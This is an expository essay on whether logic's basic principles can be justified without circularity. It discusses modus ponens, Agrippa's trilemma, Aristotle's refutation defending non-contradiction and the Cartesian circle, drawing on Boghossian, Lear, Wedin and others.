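# Justifying reason with reason: the circularity problem and the appeal to undeniable first principles

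## The problem: every argument for logic uses logic

Logic is the study of which conclusions follow from which premises. It rests on a few principles that almost every argument uses, including the principle that a statement and its denial cannot both be true, and modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". These principles are hard to justify by argument because an argument needs rules to get from its premises to its conclusion, so an argument for the basic rules seems to assume what it is meant to prove. This is the circularity problem, and philosophers have worked on it since Aristotle in the fourth century BCE. A recurring answer is that some principles need no proof because nobody can deny them without using them. Aristotle gave a version of this answer, and the novelist Ayn Rand made another central to her philosophy, Objectivism.

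Suppose Ana says that if it is raining the match is off, that it is raining, and so that the match is off. Ben accepts both premises but asks why he should accept the last step. Ana answers that if an argument has the form "P; if P then Q; therefore Q", then its conclusion follows; hers has that form; so her conclusion follows. Ben points out that this answer takes the same kind of step. Ana then appeals to the meaning of "if". A statement "if P then Q" is false whenever P is true and Q is false, so if P and "if P then Q" are both true, Q is true too; they are both true; so Q is true. This also takes the same step. Finally, she appeals to experience, arguing that if a way of reasoning has never let anyone down, we may trust it; this one never has; so we may trust it. That argument takes the same step too.

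Ana's appeal to the meaning of "if" is the defence a logic textbook would suggest. In *Knowledge of Logic*, the philosopher Paul Boghossian (2001) finds the same flaw in it, because the defence must itself use modus ponens at least once. He argues that an empirical defence has the same problem, since weighing the evidence involves steps such as "the best theory is the one with feature F; this theory has feature F; so this theory is best". A record of past successes also cannot account for how confident we are in modus ponens. Dogramaci (2010), in *Knowledge of Validity*, compares our confidence to the confidence mathematicians had in Fermat's Last Theorem after Andrew Wiles proved it, when previously they had only inductive evidence.

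### The basic laws, and the difference between a law and a rule

Four principles will recur. The symbol → stands for "if … then", ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", and ⊢ for "therefore".

| Principle | In words | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of identity | Everything is what it is ("A is A"); for statements, if P then P | A = A; P → P | If it is raining, it is raining. |
| Principle of non-contradiction | Nothing both has and lacks the same attribute at the same time in the same respect; for statements, not both P and not-P | ¬(P ∧ ¬P) | The number 7 is not both odd and not odd. |
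| Law of excluded middle | For any statement P, either P or not-P | P ∨ ¬P | Either 91 is prime or 91 is not prime. |
| Modus ponens | From P and "if P then Q" one may infer Q | P, P → Q ⊢ Q | If it is raining the match is off; it is raining; so the match is off. |

The qualifications in the law of non-contradiction matter because a ball can be red on one side and not red on the other. Non-contradiction is easy to confuse with excluded middle. Non-contradiction rules out P and not-P both holding, while excluded middle rules out the case in which neither holds.

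The table lists identity, non-contradiction and excluded middle as laws. A law is a statement, so it is true or false and can serve as a premise. The table lists modus ponens as a rule, which permits us to infer one statement from others. A rule is neither true nor false, though it either preserves truth or fails to. Many principles come in both forms. Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, write modus ponens as the statement "If P and (if P, then Q), then Q" and also give the matching pattern of inference. They do the same for universal instantiation, the principle that what holds of everything holds of each thing. As a rule, it lets us infer "this is F" from "everything is F". The familiar step from "all Fs are G" and "this is F" to "this is G" uses both rules. Universal instantiation takes us from "all Fs are G" to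 "if this is F, then this is G", and modus ponens combines that with "this is F" to give "this is G".

People can reason by the rule of modus ponens without believing the law. Someone who believes P and "if P then Q", and who regularly goes on either to believe Q or to give up one of the other two, reasons by modus ponens. Boghossian observes that she may do this without any belief about modus ponens, and even without the concept of validity. Believing the law is also no substitute for reasoning by the rule, because if Ana adds the law to her argument as a third premise, she still has to get from three premises to the conclusion. Lewis Carroll made this point in a short comic dialogue in 1895.

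### Premise-circular and rule-circular arguments

An argument is premise-circular if its conclusion is among its premises, and rule-circular if it uses a rule of inference to conclude that the rule is sound. Dogramaci gives a simple example of each. "Modus ponens is valid; therefore modus ponens is valid" is premise-circular, and almost nobody thinks such an argument could give anyone a reason to believe its conclusion. In the rule-circular example, the premises are that Mom says modus ponens is valid, and that if Mom says so, it is. The conclusion that modus ponens is valid isn't among these premises, but the argument uses modus ponens to reach it.

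Mom is not much of an authority on logic. The serious rule-circular argument, which Dogramaci also sets out, puts the meaning of "if" in her place:

1. Take any three statements of the forms P, "if P then Q" and Q, and any interpretation (any way of giving meanings to their non-logical words) that makes P and "if P then Q" true.
2. Given what "if" means, if the interpretation makes P true, then it makes Q true.
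3. It does make P true. So it makes Q true.
4. So if an interpretation of this kind makes P and "if P then Q" true, it makes Q true.
5. The choice of statements and interpretation was arbitrary, so the same holds for all of them, and modus ponens is valid.

Modus ponens does its work at step 3.

Boghossian finds two faults in premise-circular arguments. They assume what they are supposed to establish, and they can prove anything, since any claim follows from itself. A rule-circular argument does not succeed as automatically, because being allowed to use modus ponens does not guarantee that there are suitable premises from which to derive its validity. He concedes that some absurd rules can also support themselves, so anyone who defends rule-circular arguments has to say which of them count. Whether rule-circular arguments beg the question is harder to settle and depends on what a reasoner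 must already have before she may infer anything.

One strict answer to that is the principle of inferential justification, on which anyone who believes one thing on the basis of another needs justification both for the evidence and for the belief that the evidence makes the conclusion probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* illustrates it with a palm reader who predicts that Fred will die soon because a line on Fred's palm is short. We dismiss the prediction unless he has some reason to connect palm lines with length of life. If the principle applied to every step of logic, anyone who reached step 3 would already need to know that modus ponens preserves truth, and the rule-circular argument would in effect be premise-circular. Boghossian rejects the requirement as far too strong. Dogramaci grants that it is, since a demand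 for a further premise about the quality of each inference would never end. The palm reader is also a weak precedent. He lacks the premise that short lines go with short lives, and he could add it to his argument if he had evidence for it, whereas Carroll's point was that no added premise can replace a rule.

### Agrippa's modes and the trilemma

Ana might try to avoid the circle by defending modus ponens with some other rule. She could read "if P then Q" as "either not-P or Q", and then infer Q by striking out the alternative that P rules out. Ben will then ask about the rule for striking out alternatives. Ancient sceptics had a general description of this situation. Sextus Empiricus, in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, lists five "modes", or patterns of challenge, that lead a person to suspend judgement. Sextus was a sceptic of the school that took its name from Pyrrho, and he probably lived in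 the second or third century CE. He credits the modes only to later sceptics, but the biographer Diogenes Laërtius names their inventor as Agrippa, who probably lived at the end of the first century BCE. They are:

- Dispute: ordinary people and philosophers disagree about the matter, and nobody can settle it.
- Infinite regress: whatever someone offers as proof needs a further proof, and that proof needs another, without end.
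- Relativity: a thing appears a certain way to a certain observer in certain surroundings, which leaves open what it is like in itself.
- Hypothesis: to escape the regress, the arguer starts from something that he asks others to grant without proof.
- Circularity: the proof needs support from the very thing that is in question.

Dispute and relativity give the sceptic an occasion to ask for reasons, because they present a rival view. Regress, hypothesis and circularity cover every possible way of giving those reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014) explains that a chain of grounds either goes on for ever or stops, and if it stops, it stops either at the claim it began with or at something else that has no further ground. These three possibilities form the trilemma that the German philosopher Hans Albert revived in 1968 and named after Baron Münchhausen,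 who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

Mangum (2025), in *The Nature of Reasoning in Theology, Philosophy, and Mathematics*, gives the argument a mathematical form. Suppose that a person has finitely many beliefs, and draw an arrow from each belief to every belief that supports it. Anyone who follows the arrows from any belief must eventually reach one from which no arrow leaves or return to one already passed. So support ends in something foundational or runs in a circle. Mangum lists the laws of logic among the proof's assumptions, as anyone would have to, and this creates a difficulty for a sceptic who applies the trilemma to logic. Boghossian argues that if no one can have justification for the basic rules, then no one has justification for relying on them or for believing anything reached by deduction, including the sceptical conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia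 of Philosophy's entry on skepticism, the Pyrrhonians would suspend judgement about the trilemma's premises as well, and what matters is whether the rest of us accept them. Boghossian's point therefore counts against anyone who asserts that logic has no justification, but it does not provide a justification for logic.

The trilemma applies to the principle of non-contradiction. If someone defends the principle with a reason, and that reason with another, a regress begins. Each reason also relies on non-contradiction, because without it a reason for a claim does nothing to exclude the claim's denial. The usual short proof starts by supposing both P and not-P. P follows, and so does not-P, which is a contradiction, so the supposition is false and it is not the case that both P and not-P. Logicians accept this proof, but its last step uses the rule that whatever leads to a contradiction is false,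 and a person who doubts non-contradiction has no reason to grant that rule. The proof is circular in the same way as the Mom argument, because one of its steps assumes the principle even though no premise states it. The remaining option is to declare non-contradiction a starting point and offer nothing in its support.

Philosophers who think we have justified beliefs have to accept some part of the trilemma and argue that it is harmless. Foundationalists accept that chains of reasons stop. They hold that some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs, and that the rest depend on these. Coherentists, in the most common version of their view, deny that support runs in a line. They hold that beliefs are justified together, as members of a system whose parts fit and explain one another. Infinitists accept the endless chain and hold that a belief is justified when an unending series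 of new reasons is available to the believer.

The law of non-contradiction is awkward for coherentists to justify, because a coherent system must at least be consistent, which means free of contradiction. Infinitists have trouble with rules of inference as well as logical laws. *Infinitism in Epistemology*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes one version on which complete justification for a belief requires a further infinite series of reasons for every inference along the chain. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, and 950 of them answered the question about justification. About 25% accepted or leaned towards a non-reliabilist foundationalism, 24% coherentism and 2% infinitism. The largest group, 34%, favoured reliabilism, on which a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it. Many reliabilists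 are also foundationalists, since a reliable process need not start from other beliefs. The question was about justification in general, so the figures are only weak evidence of what philosophers think about logic.

### Three questions

When Ben asks why he should trust modus ponens, he could be asking any of three things:

- Truth: is the law true, or does the rule preserve truth?
- Justification: are we justified in relying on it?
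- Persuasion: could argument bring round someone who denies it?

An answer to one of these questions need not answer the others. A belief can be true without being justified. Suppose that, by chance, people with short lifelines really did live shorter lives. A palm reader who believed this on a hunch would have a true belief but no justification for it. In the same way, a law of logic could hold without anyone having good grounds to believe it.

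Having good reason to rely on a rule also doesn't show that the rule always preserves truth. Statistical inference lets us conclude "this is G" from "this is F" and "99.999% of Fs are G", so long as we have no reason to think otherwise. Everyone rightly reasons this way, but the premises can be true and the conclusion false. As Dogramaci points out, Ringo Starr is a person and 99.999% of people are not Ringo Starr, yet it is false that Ringo Starr is not Ringo Starr.

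Persuasion is different from both. If a sceptic refuses to take any step of modus ponens, no argument that uses modus ponens will move him, and it is hard to see what other argument would. This leaves open whether the rest of us have justification for the rule. Philosophers who defend rule-circular arguments therefore do not recommend them for persuading sceptics. They think people who already reason by a rule can use such an argument to gain justification for believing that the rule is valid. Successful persuasion also proves little, since a clever speaker can convince people of a falsehood. Someone who denies the law of non-contradiction may fall silent because he cannot state his view without undermining it, but we would still have to ask whether the law is true or he is merely unable to argue against it.

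### "Assumed" and "basic"

Basic beliefs are different from assumptions, although critics of foundationalism often describe it as the view that we must assume something. A person assumes a principle, in the sense that matters here, when she chooses it and could have chosen another, as geometers do when they include Euclid's parallel postulate in one theory and replace it in another. A basic belief is one that is justified without argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two likely examples from the philosopher James Pryor: the belief that one has a headache and the belief that black is not white. Nobody chooses these beliefs, and they do not seem to rest on any others.

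Sextus Empiricus aimed his mode of hypothesis at assumptions, and it is a strong objection to them. He argues that if one side may assume a principle, the other side has as much right to assume its opposite. Assuming a true principle instead of proving it only makes it suspect, and if the principle is false, everything built on it is unsound. And if assuming things counted towards proof, we could simply assume the conclusion. These arguments don't obviously apply to basic beliefs. A woman with a headache is not assuming that she has one, and a bystander who assumes she has none has less authority on the subject than she does. To apply the objection to a supposedly basic belief, a critic has to show that it is really an assumption.

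Some philosophers accept something close to that. On the view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "positism", chains of reasons end in posits, which we must accept without justification. On one version, these are whatever anyone must presuppose to justify anything at all. The obvious objection is that needing a belief doesn't count in its favor, since we may be unable to do without a belief that nothing supports.

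Foundationalists about logic therefore need to explain what makes the basic rules basic. In *Meaning and Justification*, Schechter and Enoch (2006) agree that justification must end somewhere and that a basic rule is a plausible place, but they find this unsatisfactory as it stands. Boghossian tests the more specific proposal that a belief is reasonable by default if every justification a thinker has presupposes it, so that she can neither justify nor refute it. He then imagines someone who takes the negation of non-contradiction as basic. The proposal would make her belief reasonable, which seems absurd. Self-evidence is no better as a test, since people found the parallel postulate self-evident for a very long time. Boghossian's example counts against the proposal only if someone could really think that way, and Aristotle, who agreed that proof has to stop somewhere, argued that nobody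 can.

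## Aristotle: what cannot be proved can be defended by refutation

Aristotle dealt with the regress of reasons in *Posterior Analytics*, centuries before Agrippa listed his modes. The treatise is about demonstration, his name for a deduction that gives scientific knowledge of its conclusion. The premises of a demonstration must be true and state the cause of the conclusion, and we must know them before the conclusion and know them better. So anyone who knows a conclusion by demonstration already knows its premises, and we can ask how they know those.

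Aristotle reports two wrong answers, both of which assume that demonstration is the only way to know anything. Some infer that there is no knowledge, because either each premise needs another behind it, and nobody can get through an infinite series, or the series stops at undemonstrated premises. Nobody would know those premises, and whatever we derived from them would hold only on the supposition that they are true. Others think that we can demonstrate everything, because demonstrations can be circular.

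Aristotle rejects the assumption that all knowledge comes from demonstration. He argues that we must know some premises without demonstrating them, because we have to know a demonstration's premises before its conclusion and the regress has to end. That makes him a foundationalist. But his argument shows only that if we know anything by demonstration, we also know something without it, and a person who doubts that we know anything by demonstration could accept that. It also leaves open how we know the starting points. Lennox (2025), in *Axioms and Their Validation in Aristotle and Ayn Rand*, observes that Aristotle admits the force of the challenge and at this stage merely asserts that knowledge has a source other than demonstration.

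### Circular proof yields only "if A, then A"

Aristotle replies more fully to those who favour circular demonstration. He argues that a premise must be prior to its conclusion, and that nothing can be both prior and posterior to the same thing. He allows that an argument may go from what is better known to us to what is more basic in nature, but he doubts that this is demonstration in the strict sense. In an example from later in the treatise, we see that the planets do not twinkle and infer that they are near, but their nearness is what explains why they do not twinkle.

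Suppose someone joins these two arguments into a circle. If the planets are near, they do not twinkle; if they do not twinkle, they are near; so if the planets are near, they are near. Aristotle uses letters to show that every circle ends like this, however many steps it has. In an ordinary chain, "if A, then B" and "if B, then C" give "if A, then C". In a circle C is A again, so the result is "if A, then A". This is the law of identity for statements, which would hold even if the planets were far away. Aristotle says that arguing in a circle makes it easy to prove anything. He adds that a circle needs terms that imply one another, as nearness and not twinkling do here, and that such terms are rare in actual demonstrations.

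A circular proof of non-contradiction would therefore show only that if the principle holds, it holds, which someone who denies the principle can accept. This objection is decisive against premise-circular arguments, but it does not obviously apply to rule-circular ones. Aristotle gets "if A, then A" by following a chain of premises back to its start, and a rule of inference is not one of those premises.

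### Perception, induction and the axioms

In the last chapter of the treatise, II.19, Aristotle asks how we come to know first principles. He thinks it would be strange if we were born with knowledge more accurate than any demonstration and failed to notice it. But we cannot acquire the principles from nothing either, since all learning starts from something we already know. So we must begin with a lesser capacity, sense perception, which all animals have. In some animals, perceptions persist as memories. Many memories of the same thing make up an experience, and from experience human beings grasp what the many cases have in common. Aristotle compares this to a rout in battle, where one soldier makes a stand, then another, until the formation is restored. We perceive an individual, Callias, but we perceive him as a man, and from "man" we go on to "animal" and to wider kinds. Aristotle calls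 this process induction, and he calls the state of mind that grasps the principles *nous*, translated as "intuition" or "reason".

Most scholars read the chapter as an account of how we reach the principles. Bronstein (2012) thinks its main purpose is to identify perception as the earlier knowledge we start from, which would make it less surprising that Aristotle leaves so much out.

Little of this helps with non-contradiction. Lennox points out that Aristotle's example is the ascent from individual men to "man" and "animal", and that the only reason to extend the account to logical axioms is that Aristotle states his conclusion generally. Aristotle does say repeatedly that we learn either by demonstration or by induction. Since he rules out demonstration for the axioms, he seems committed to induction, but he never explains how it would work.

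It is hard to see how induction could justify an axiom such as non-contradiction. Aristotle defines an axiom as something a pupil must know in order to learn anything at all. If induction is a way of learning, we would need the axiom before we could learn it by induction. Someone who has seen a hundred red balls, and never one that was also not red, has evidence for non-contradiction only if seeing that a ball is red already counts against its being not red. Perhaps a child relies on the principle from the start and only later puts it into words. Induction would then explain how we come to state the axiom, but not why we may rely on it.

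Aristotle also notices that proofs hardly ever state non-contradiction as a premise. They need to do so only when the conclusion has the form "this and not its opposite", and even then only for a single attribute. If man is an animal and not a non-animal, we can conclude that Callias is an animal and not a non-animal, even if Callias were both a man and not a man. Lennox infers that demonstration presupposes non-contradiction and excluded middle but does not usually use them as premises. Lear (1980), in *Proof by refutation*, draws the same lesson that Carroll drew for modus ponens. We reject not-P simply because we have accepted P, not because we have also adopted a law, though we can afterwards describe this practice with one.

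### The firmest principle

Aristotle, in *Book IV (Γ)*, of the *Metaphysics*, comes back to the axioms from another side. They are true of everything that exists, so they fall to the philosopher, who studies being in general, and not to the geometer, who uses them only as far as geometry extends. The firmest of them all is non-contradiction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Non-contradiction*, he arguably states it in three versions:

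- Things: nothing can both have and lack an attribute, given the usual qualifications about time and respect.
- Beliefs: nobody can believe that the same thing is and is not.
- Assertions: opposite assertions cannot be true at the same time.

The versions about things and about assertions are closely related. The version about beliefs is different, because it could be true while the others were false if the world contained contradictions that human minds could not believe. This version also looks false as psychology, since most people have conflicting beliefs. Lear answers that Aristotle means nobody can believe a contradiction he recognises as one. Someone can believe that Menelaus was king of Sparta but not of Lacedaemon if he does not know that these are the same place. Aristotle may instead mean only that nobody can *rationally* believe a contradiction.

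For Aristotle, the firmest principle is one that nobody can be mistaken about. Such a principle must be the best known, because people make mistakes about things they do not know. It also cannot be a hypothesis, because anyone who understands anything must already have it. A hypothesis, in the *Posterior Analytics*, is something provable that a teacher assumes without proof and the pupil accepts. If Aristotle is right, the mode of hypothesis does not apply to the principle of non-contradiction, since nobody chooses that principle from several options. Wedin (2004), in *Aristotle on the Firmness of the Principle of Non-Contradiction*, finds a gap in Aristotle's reasoning, since it is unclear why immunity to error should make a principle part of all understanding. A person may understand a great deal without ever having considered a certain principle, even if she could not be mistaken about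 it once she did.

Aristotle still has to show that nobody can be mistaken about non-contradiction, and he argues from the nature of belief. With an example of Wedin's, the argument runs:

1. Nothing can have contrary properties at the same time.
2. Believing that Simmias is short and believing that Simmias is not short are contrary properties of the believer.
3. So nobody can have both beliefs at the same time.

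Heraclitus, an earlier Greek philosopher whose sayings often sound contradictory, seems to be a counterexample. Aristotle replies that people do not necessarily believe what they say.

The argument uses non-contradiction to get step 1, as Aristotle admits. Wedin sees nothing wrong with this, because the conclusion is only that nobody can believe the opposite of the principle, not that the principle is true. Lear, who returned to the argument in 1988, thinks Aristotle has begged the question if the principle is false but not if it is true. That is a fair description, but it doesn't help a reader who does not yet know whether the principle is true.

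Step 2 is worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it confuses believing that something is not so with not believing that it is so. Believing that Simmias is not short doesn't by itself rule out also believing that he is short, and whether someone can hold both beliefs is the question in dispute. Lear also calls the premise extremely dubious, and Graham Priest, a philosopher who accepts some contradictions, rejects it.

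Even if both steps are sound, the conclusion may be too weak. Wedin distinguishes believing a particular contradiction from denying the principle. Someone might believe that some contradiction is true without believing any particular contradiction. Cohen (1986), in *Aristotle on the Principle of Non-Contradiction*, gives an example with a similar structure. A person can think of each claim that if she believes it, it is true, yet still not think that all her beliefs are true, because she knows she makes mistakes.

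### The refutation, step by step

Some people demand a proof of the principle of non-contradiction. Aristotle attributes this to a lack of education, since an educated person knows which things need a demonstration and which do not. If everything needed one, there would be an infinite regress and no demonstration at all. He challenges anyone who accepts that some things need no demonstration to name a principle with a better claim to be among them. He then says that we can still demonstrate "negatively", or by refutation, that the denial of non-contradiction is impossible.

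Elenctic refutation takes its name from *elenchos*, the Greek word for refutation. Socrates' method was to get someone to agree to various claims and then show that they conflicted with what the person had first proposed. This seems hopeless against someone who denies non-contradiction, because he does not mind if his claims conflict. Aristotle therefore looks for something the opponent accepts that is *not* contradictory.

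Aristotle asks only that the opponent say something that means something, both to himself and to another person. He does not ask for a statement that something is or is not the case, because that demand might seem to assume the point at issue. A single word is enough. Aristotle uses "human being", which he defines, for the sake of the example, as "two-footed animal".

1. The opponent says "human being" and means something by it.
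2. The word has one meaning, or a limited number of meanings, in which case we can give each of them a word of its own. A word with an unlimited number of meanings would mean nothing, and nobody could reason with it, even in private.
3. Let its one meaning be "two-footed animal". Then for anything that is a human being, to be a human being is to be a two-footed animal.
4. So "being a human being" and "not being a human being" do not mean the same.
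5. If it is true to say of something that it is a human being, it must be a two-footed animal.
6. What must be so cannot fail to be so. It is therefore impossible for this thing not to be a two-footed animal.
7. So it cannot be true at the same time to say that the same thing is a human being and is not a human being.

The opponent may object that other people might use "not human being" for what we call a human being. Aristotle replies that he is asking whether a thing can be and not be human in fact, not in name. The opponent may also answer the question "is this a human being?" with "yes, and it is also not one". Aristotle says that this does not answer the question, since the thing may also be pale, tall and countless other things, and the opponent should list all of them or none. But Aristotle's reply treats "not a human being" as one more attribute that the question did not ask about,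 whereas the opponent thinks it belongs to the answer.

Aristotle thinks he has avoided begging the question because his opponent supplies the assumption. He says that the opponent, "while disowning reason", "listens to reason". This is a good defence of steps 1 and 2, which the opponent grants as soon as he speaks, but it does not cover the later steps. As Lear observes, the opponent can agree that it is impossible for a thing to be and not be a human being, and then add that it is possible as well. To stop him, we have to insist that "impossible" excludes "possible", which relies on the principle of non-contradiction again. So the refutation is rule-circular, though not premise-circular.

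### From one meaning to no contradictions

Aristotle's definition does not give enough support for the step from what a word means to what can be true of a thing. "Human being" and "not human being" differ in meaning, but so do "pale" and "musical", and both of those apply to some lyre-players. Aristotle himself recognizes that two words can be true of one thing without meaning the same thing. He must therefore explain why "human being" and "not human being" cannot both be true of someone when "pale" and "musical" can.

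Step 5 is supposed to do this, but its "must" is ambiguous. A bachelor must be unmarried in the sense that nobody who is married counts as a bachelor, but it does not follow that a bachelor is unable to marry. In the same way, the definition of "human being" gives us "necessarily, if this is a human being, it is a two-footed animal", but step 6 needs the stronger claim "if this is a human being, then it is necessarily a two-footed animal".

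Aristotle gets the stronger claim from his theory of substance and essence. A substance, in the basic sense, is an individual such as a person or a horse, and its essence is what it is to be that thing. Socrates would still be Socrates if he lost his tan or forgot his music, but not if he stopped being human. On Lear's reading, "human being" picks Socrates out as what he is, so if he is anything at all, he is a two-footed animal.

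Aristotle accuses those who deny non-contradiction of doing away with substance. If being human were compatible with being not human, no one would be essentially human, and every attribute would be an accident, his term for an attribute that a thing can gain or lose. He argues that this is impossible because accidents must belong to something. The pale thing is musical only because some man is both pale and musical. Without the man, we could keep adding accidents forever and never describe anything.

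This makes the refutation depend on a theory that the opponent has no reason to accept. Lear concedes that it persuades only those who believe in substances and essences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is also unclear how the argument would go if the opponent had chosen a word for a quality, such as "red", or for something that does not exist, such as "goat-stag".

Aristotle's argument seems to need essences. Suppose the definition guarantees only that whatever is a human being is a two-footed animal. This directly supports the law of identity, that every human being is a human being. Most people would also infer that nothing is a human being without being a two-footed animal, and so that nothing both is and is not a human being. But someone who believes in a few true contradictions can accept the law of identity and still maintain that a certain individual both is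 and is not a human being, a position that only the law of non-contradiction rules out.

Lear thinks the refutation contains a valid point that does not depend on substances. "An assertion divides up the world", he writes. To say that the door is shut is to exclude its not being shut, so a person who says that it is shut, and then that it is not, has cancelled the first assertion rather than made a second. This is persuasive about someone who answers "both" to everything, since he never excludes anything and so never tells us anything. It has less force against someone who says "both" about one or two peculiar cases and gives ordinary answers about doors. Aristotle has the first sort of person in mind. Early in the refutation he says that "not everything will be so and not so", which is a much weaker claim than that nothing will be. Jan Łukasiewicz made this objection in 1910, and Priest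 has made it since.

### Silence, action and persuasion

An opponent who says nothing escapes the refutation. Aristotle thinks it absurd to argue with him, because he is no better than a plant insofar as he refuses to reason. Cratylus, a follower of Heraclitus, reportedly stopped speaking and only moved his finger.

But even a silent person acts. Later in the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle describes a man who sets off for Megara instead of staying at home when he thinks he ought to go there, and who does not walk into a well or over a precipice in his way. Evidently he does not think that falling in is equally good and not good. So he judges one course to be better than another, and, Aristotle says, he must also judge that one thing is a man and another is not. Lear concludes that when a man claims to reject non-contradiction, his actions are a far better guide to his beliefs than his words.

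Perhaps the man who walks round the well only acts *as if* he had such beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that anyone who says this needs to explain how acting as if one believed differs from believing, which is not easy. A more serious limit is that his behaviour need not show much. He thinks that falling in is bad and does not also think it good, but he may still think that some contradiction is true about a subject that never affects where he walks.

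In the following chapter Aristotle separates people who reject non-contradiction because they are puzzled from people who do so for the sake of argument. The puzzled ones have usually been thinking about change or perception. They see opposites come out of the same thing and suppose that it must have contained both, or they notice that the same wine tastes sweet to one person and not to another. Aristotle removes the apparent contradiction by specifying in what respect each claim is true. A thing can be both hot and cold potentially, but not actually. If you cross your fingers and touch a pebble, you feel two objects and see one, but these perceptions come from different senses.

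People who argue for the sake of argument cannot be helped in this way. Refutation is meant for them, but Aristotle does not expect much from it, since they are also the people least likely to be persuaded. They demand to be forced to admit that they contradict themselves. He says they are asking for the impossible, because by their own account contradicting themselves does not mean they have lost the argument.

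### What the refutation is meant to establish

If the refutation will not persuade its target, what is it for? Cohen considers this question more fundamental than what the arguments succeed in showing. Aristotle seems to argue for a principle he thinks cannot be demonstrated, and Cohen suspects that Aristotle is not always clear about what he is doing.

On the most ambitious reading, Aristotle wants to show that the principle of non-contradiction is *true*. The argument is then that the opponent means something, which he could not do unless the world conformed to the principle, so the world does conform to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with the transcendental arguments that Kant later made famous. Terence Irwin, in a book that Lennox cites, holds that the *Posterior Analytics* had failed to justify first principles and that Aristotle tried again here with a stronger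 form of dialectic, which is reasoning by question and answer. The text gives this reading some support, since step 7 is about what can be true of a thing and not about what anyone thinks. But a premise about what we can mean seems to support only a conclusion about how we must think. Modern critics have made the same complaint against transcendental arguments in general.

Lear thinks the argument aims to show that nobody can *disbelieve* the principle of non-contradiction. He takes it to be meant for the reader, or for students listening in Plato's Academy, rather than for the opponent. A student drawn to Heraclitus learns from it that she has always believed in non-contradiction and was wrong about her own beliefs. This explains why Aristotle is not troubled by an opponent who cheerfully accepts every contradiction. In 1988 Lear added that non-contradiction belongs to both the order of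 thought and the order of reality, so we need not ask which imposes it on the other, though a sceptic would want an argument for that claim.

Other scholars think Aristotle has a more modest aim. Lennox reports that Robert Bolton argued in 1994 that the refutation follows the rules for a kind of dialectic described in Aristotle's *Sophistical Refutations*. In this kind of dialectic, a questioner tests a person's position using that person's own admissions, without trying to prove a thesis of his own. Alan Code coined the term "meta-elenchus" for Aristotle's reflections on what both sides must tacitly accept before they can have a rational debate. Lennox agrees with Bolton and Code that the refutation does not prove the principle of non-contradiction. In his view, it shows that the principle is an *axiom*, because anyone who tries to deny it must rely on it. He finds the same pattern in Ayn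 Rand.

The modest reading fits Aristotle's own statements best. He says that he has shown non-contradiction to be the most indisputable principle, and repeats this in his summary, but he insists throughout that nobody can demonstrate it. Showing that a principle is indisputable need not explain what justifies us in believing it. Bolton looks for that justification in II.19, where Aristotle traces first principles to perception and induction. Irwin disagrees, and II.19 contains no example of anyone learning a law of logic.

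## Descartes, Hume, Reid and Kant: can the mind vouch for itself? (1641 to 1787)

Aristotle assumed that human beings can grasp first principles, and he asked how they do it. Descartes, in *Meditations* (1641), asked whether we can trust our minds at all. He supposed that a powerful God might have given us a nature that goes wrong even about what seems most evident, such as that two and three make five. This doubt extends to logic, since a person with such a nature might find modus ponens obvious even if it did not preserve truth. Any argument against the doubt has to use the mind being doubted.

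### The Cartesian circle

Descartes first finds something he cannot doubt, which is that he exists while he is thinking. He notes that he is certain of this only because he perceives it clearly and distinctly. A perception is clear when it is present and open to an attentive mind, and distinct when it is also sharply separated from everything else. He therefore proposes a general rule, that whatever he perceives clearly and distinctly is true, and he tries to prove it:

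1. I clearly and distinctly perceive that I have an idea of a perfect God, and that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect.
2. Only a perfect God could have caused this idea, so God exists.
3. All deception depends on some defect, so God is not a deceiver.
4. God gave me a nature that compels me to believe what I perceive clearly and distinctly. If such a belief were false, God would be to blame.
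5. So whatever I perceive clearly and distinctly is true.

Descartes seems to have no reason to offer for step 1 except step 5. The theologian Antoine Arnauld made this objection in comments that Descartes published with the book. Lemos's encyclopedia entry *Epistemology, Circularity in* (2005) states the problem as two claims. Descartes can be certain of the rule only if he is first certain that a non-deceiving God exists, and he can be certain that such a God exists only if he is first certain of the rule. If both claims are true, he can't be certain of the rule or of God's existence.

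The proof is not premise-circular, because the rule is not one of its premises. It is closer to a rule-circular argument, but it relies on a way of forming beliefs instead of a rule of inference.

### Descartes's reply about remembered proofs

Descartes answered by distinguishing what we clearly perceive now from what we remember having clearly perceived. While we attend to a proof, we cannot help believing each step. Later we may remember only that we proved the conclusion, and then we need to know that God does not deceive us. An atheist who studies geometry can be clearly aware that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. But he has no answer if someone later suggests that his nature deceives him, so Descartes denies that he has knowledge in the strict sense.

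The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thinks Descartes is asking here whether the fact we remember, that we deduced a conclusion from evident principles, is enough to establish that the conclusion is true. In a passage that Heller (1996) quotes in *Painted Mules and the Cartesian Circle*, Frankfurt rejects the reading that Descartes is claiming God makes our memories accurate.

Descartes also argues that nobody can doubt the simplest truths, such as that what has happened cannot not have happened. To doubt such a truth we must think of it, and we cannot think of it without believing it. This is an early argument for undeniable principles, but it does not rule out Descartes's own doubt, because a person can doubt "whatever seems most evident to me" without having any particular truth in mind. Descartes says that when he thinks of God's power, he admits he could be wrong about anything, but when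 he thinks of two and three making five, he is sure again. Wedin, discussing Aristotle, similarly distinguished believing a particular contradiction from denying the principle of non-contradiction.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes’ Epistemology* (1997) explains why this causes trouble for the proof. Some interpreters think the doubt never applied to a special class of truths, which includes the premises about God. They have to explain why it applies to "two and three make five" but not to the principle that a cause has as much reality as its effect, which is hardly more obvious. Others think the doubt applies to everything, and that Descartes accepts his premises because he cannot help it while he attends to them. They have to explain why the doubt does not return as soon as his attention wanders. Newman and Nelson suggest that, after enough meditation, God's existence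 becomes as self-evident as the fact that two is even, so a deceiving God is no longer thinkable. This solution can help only a reader who reaches that state.

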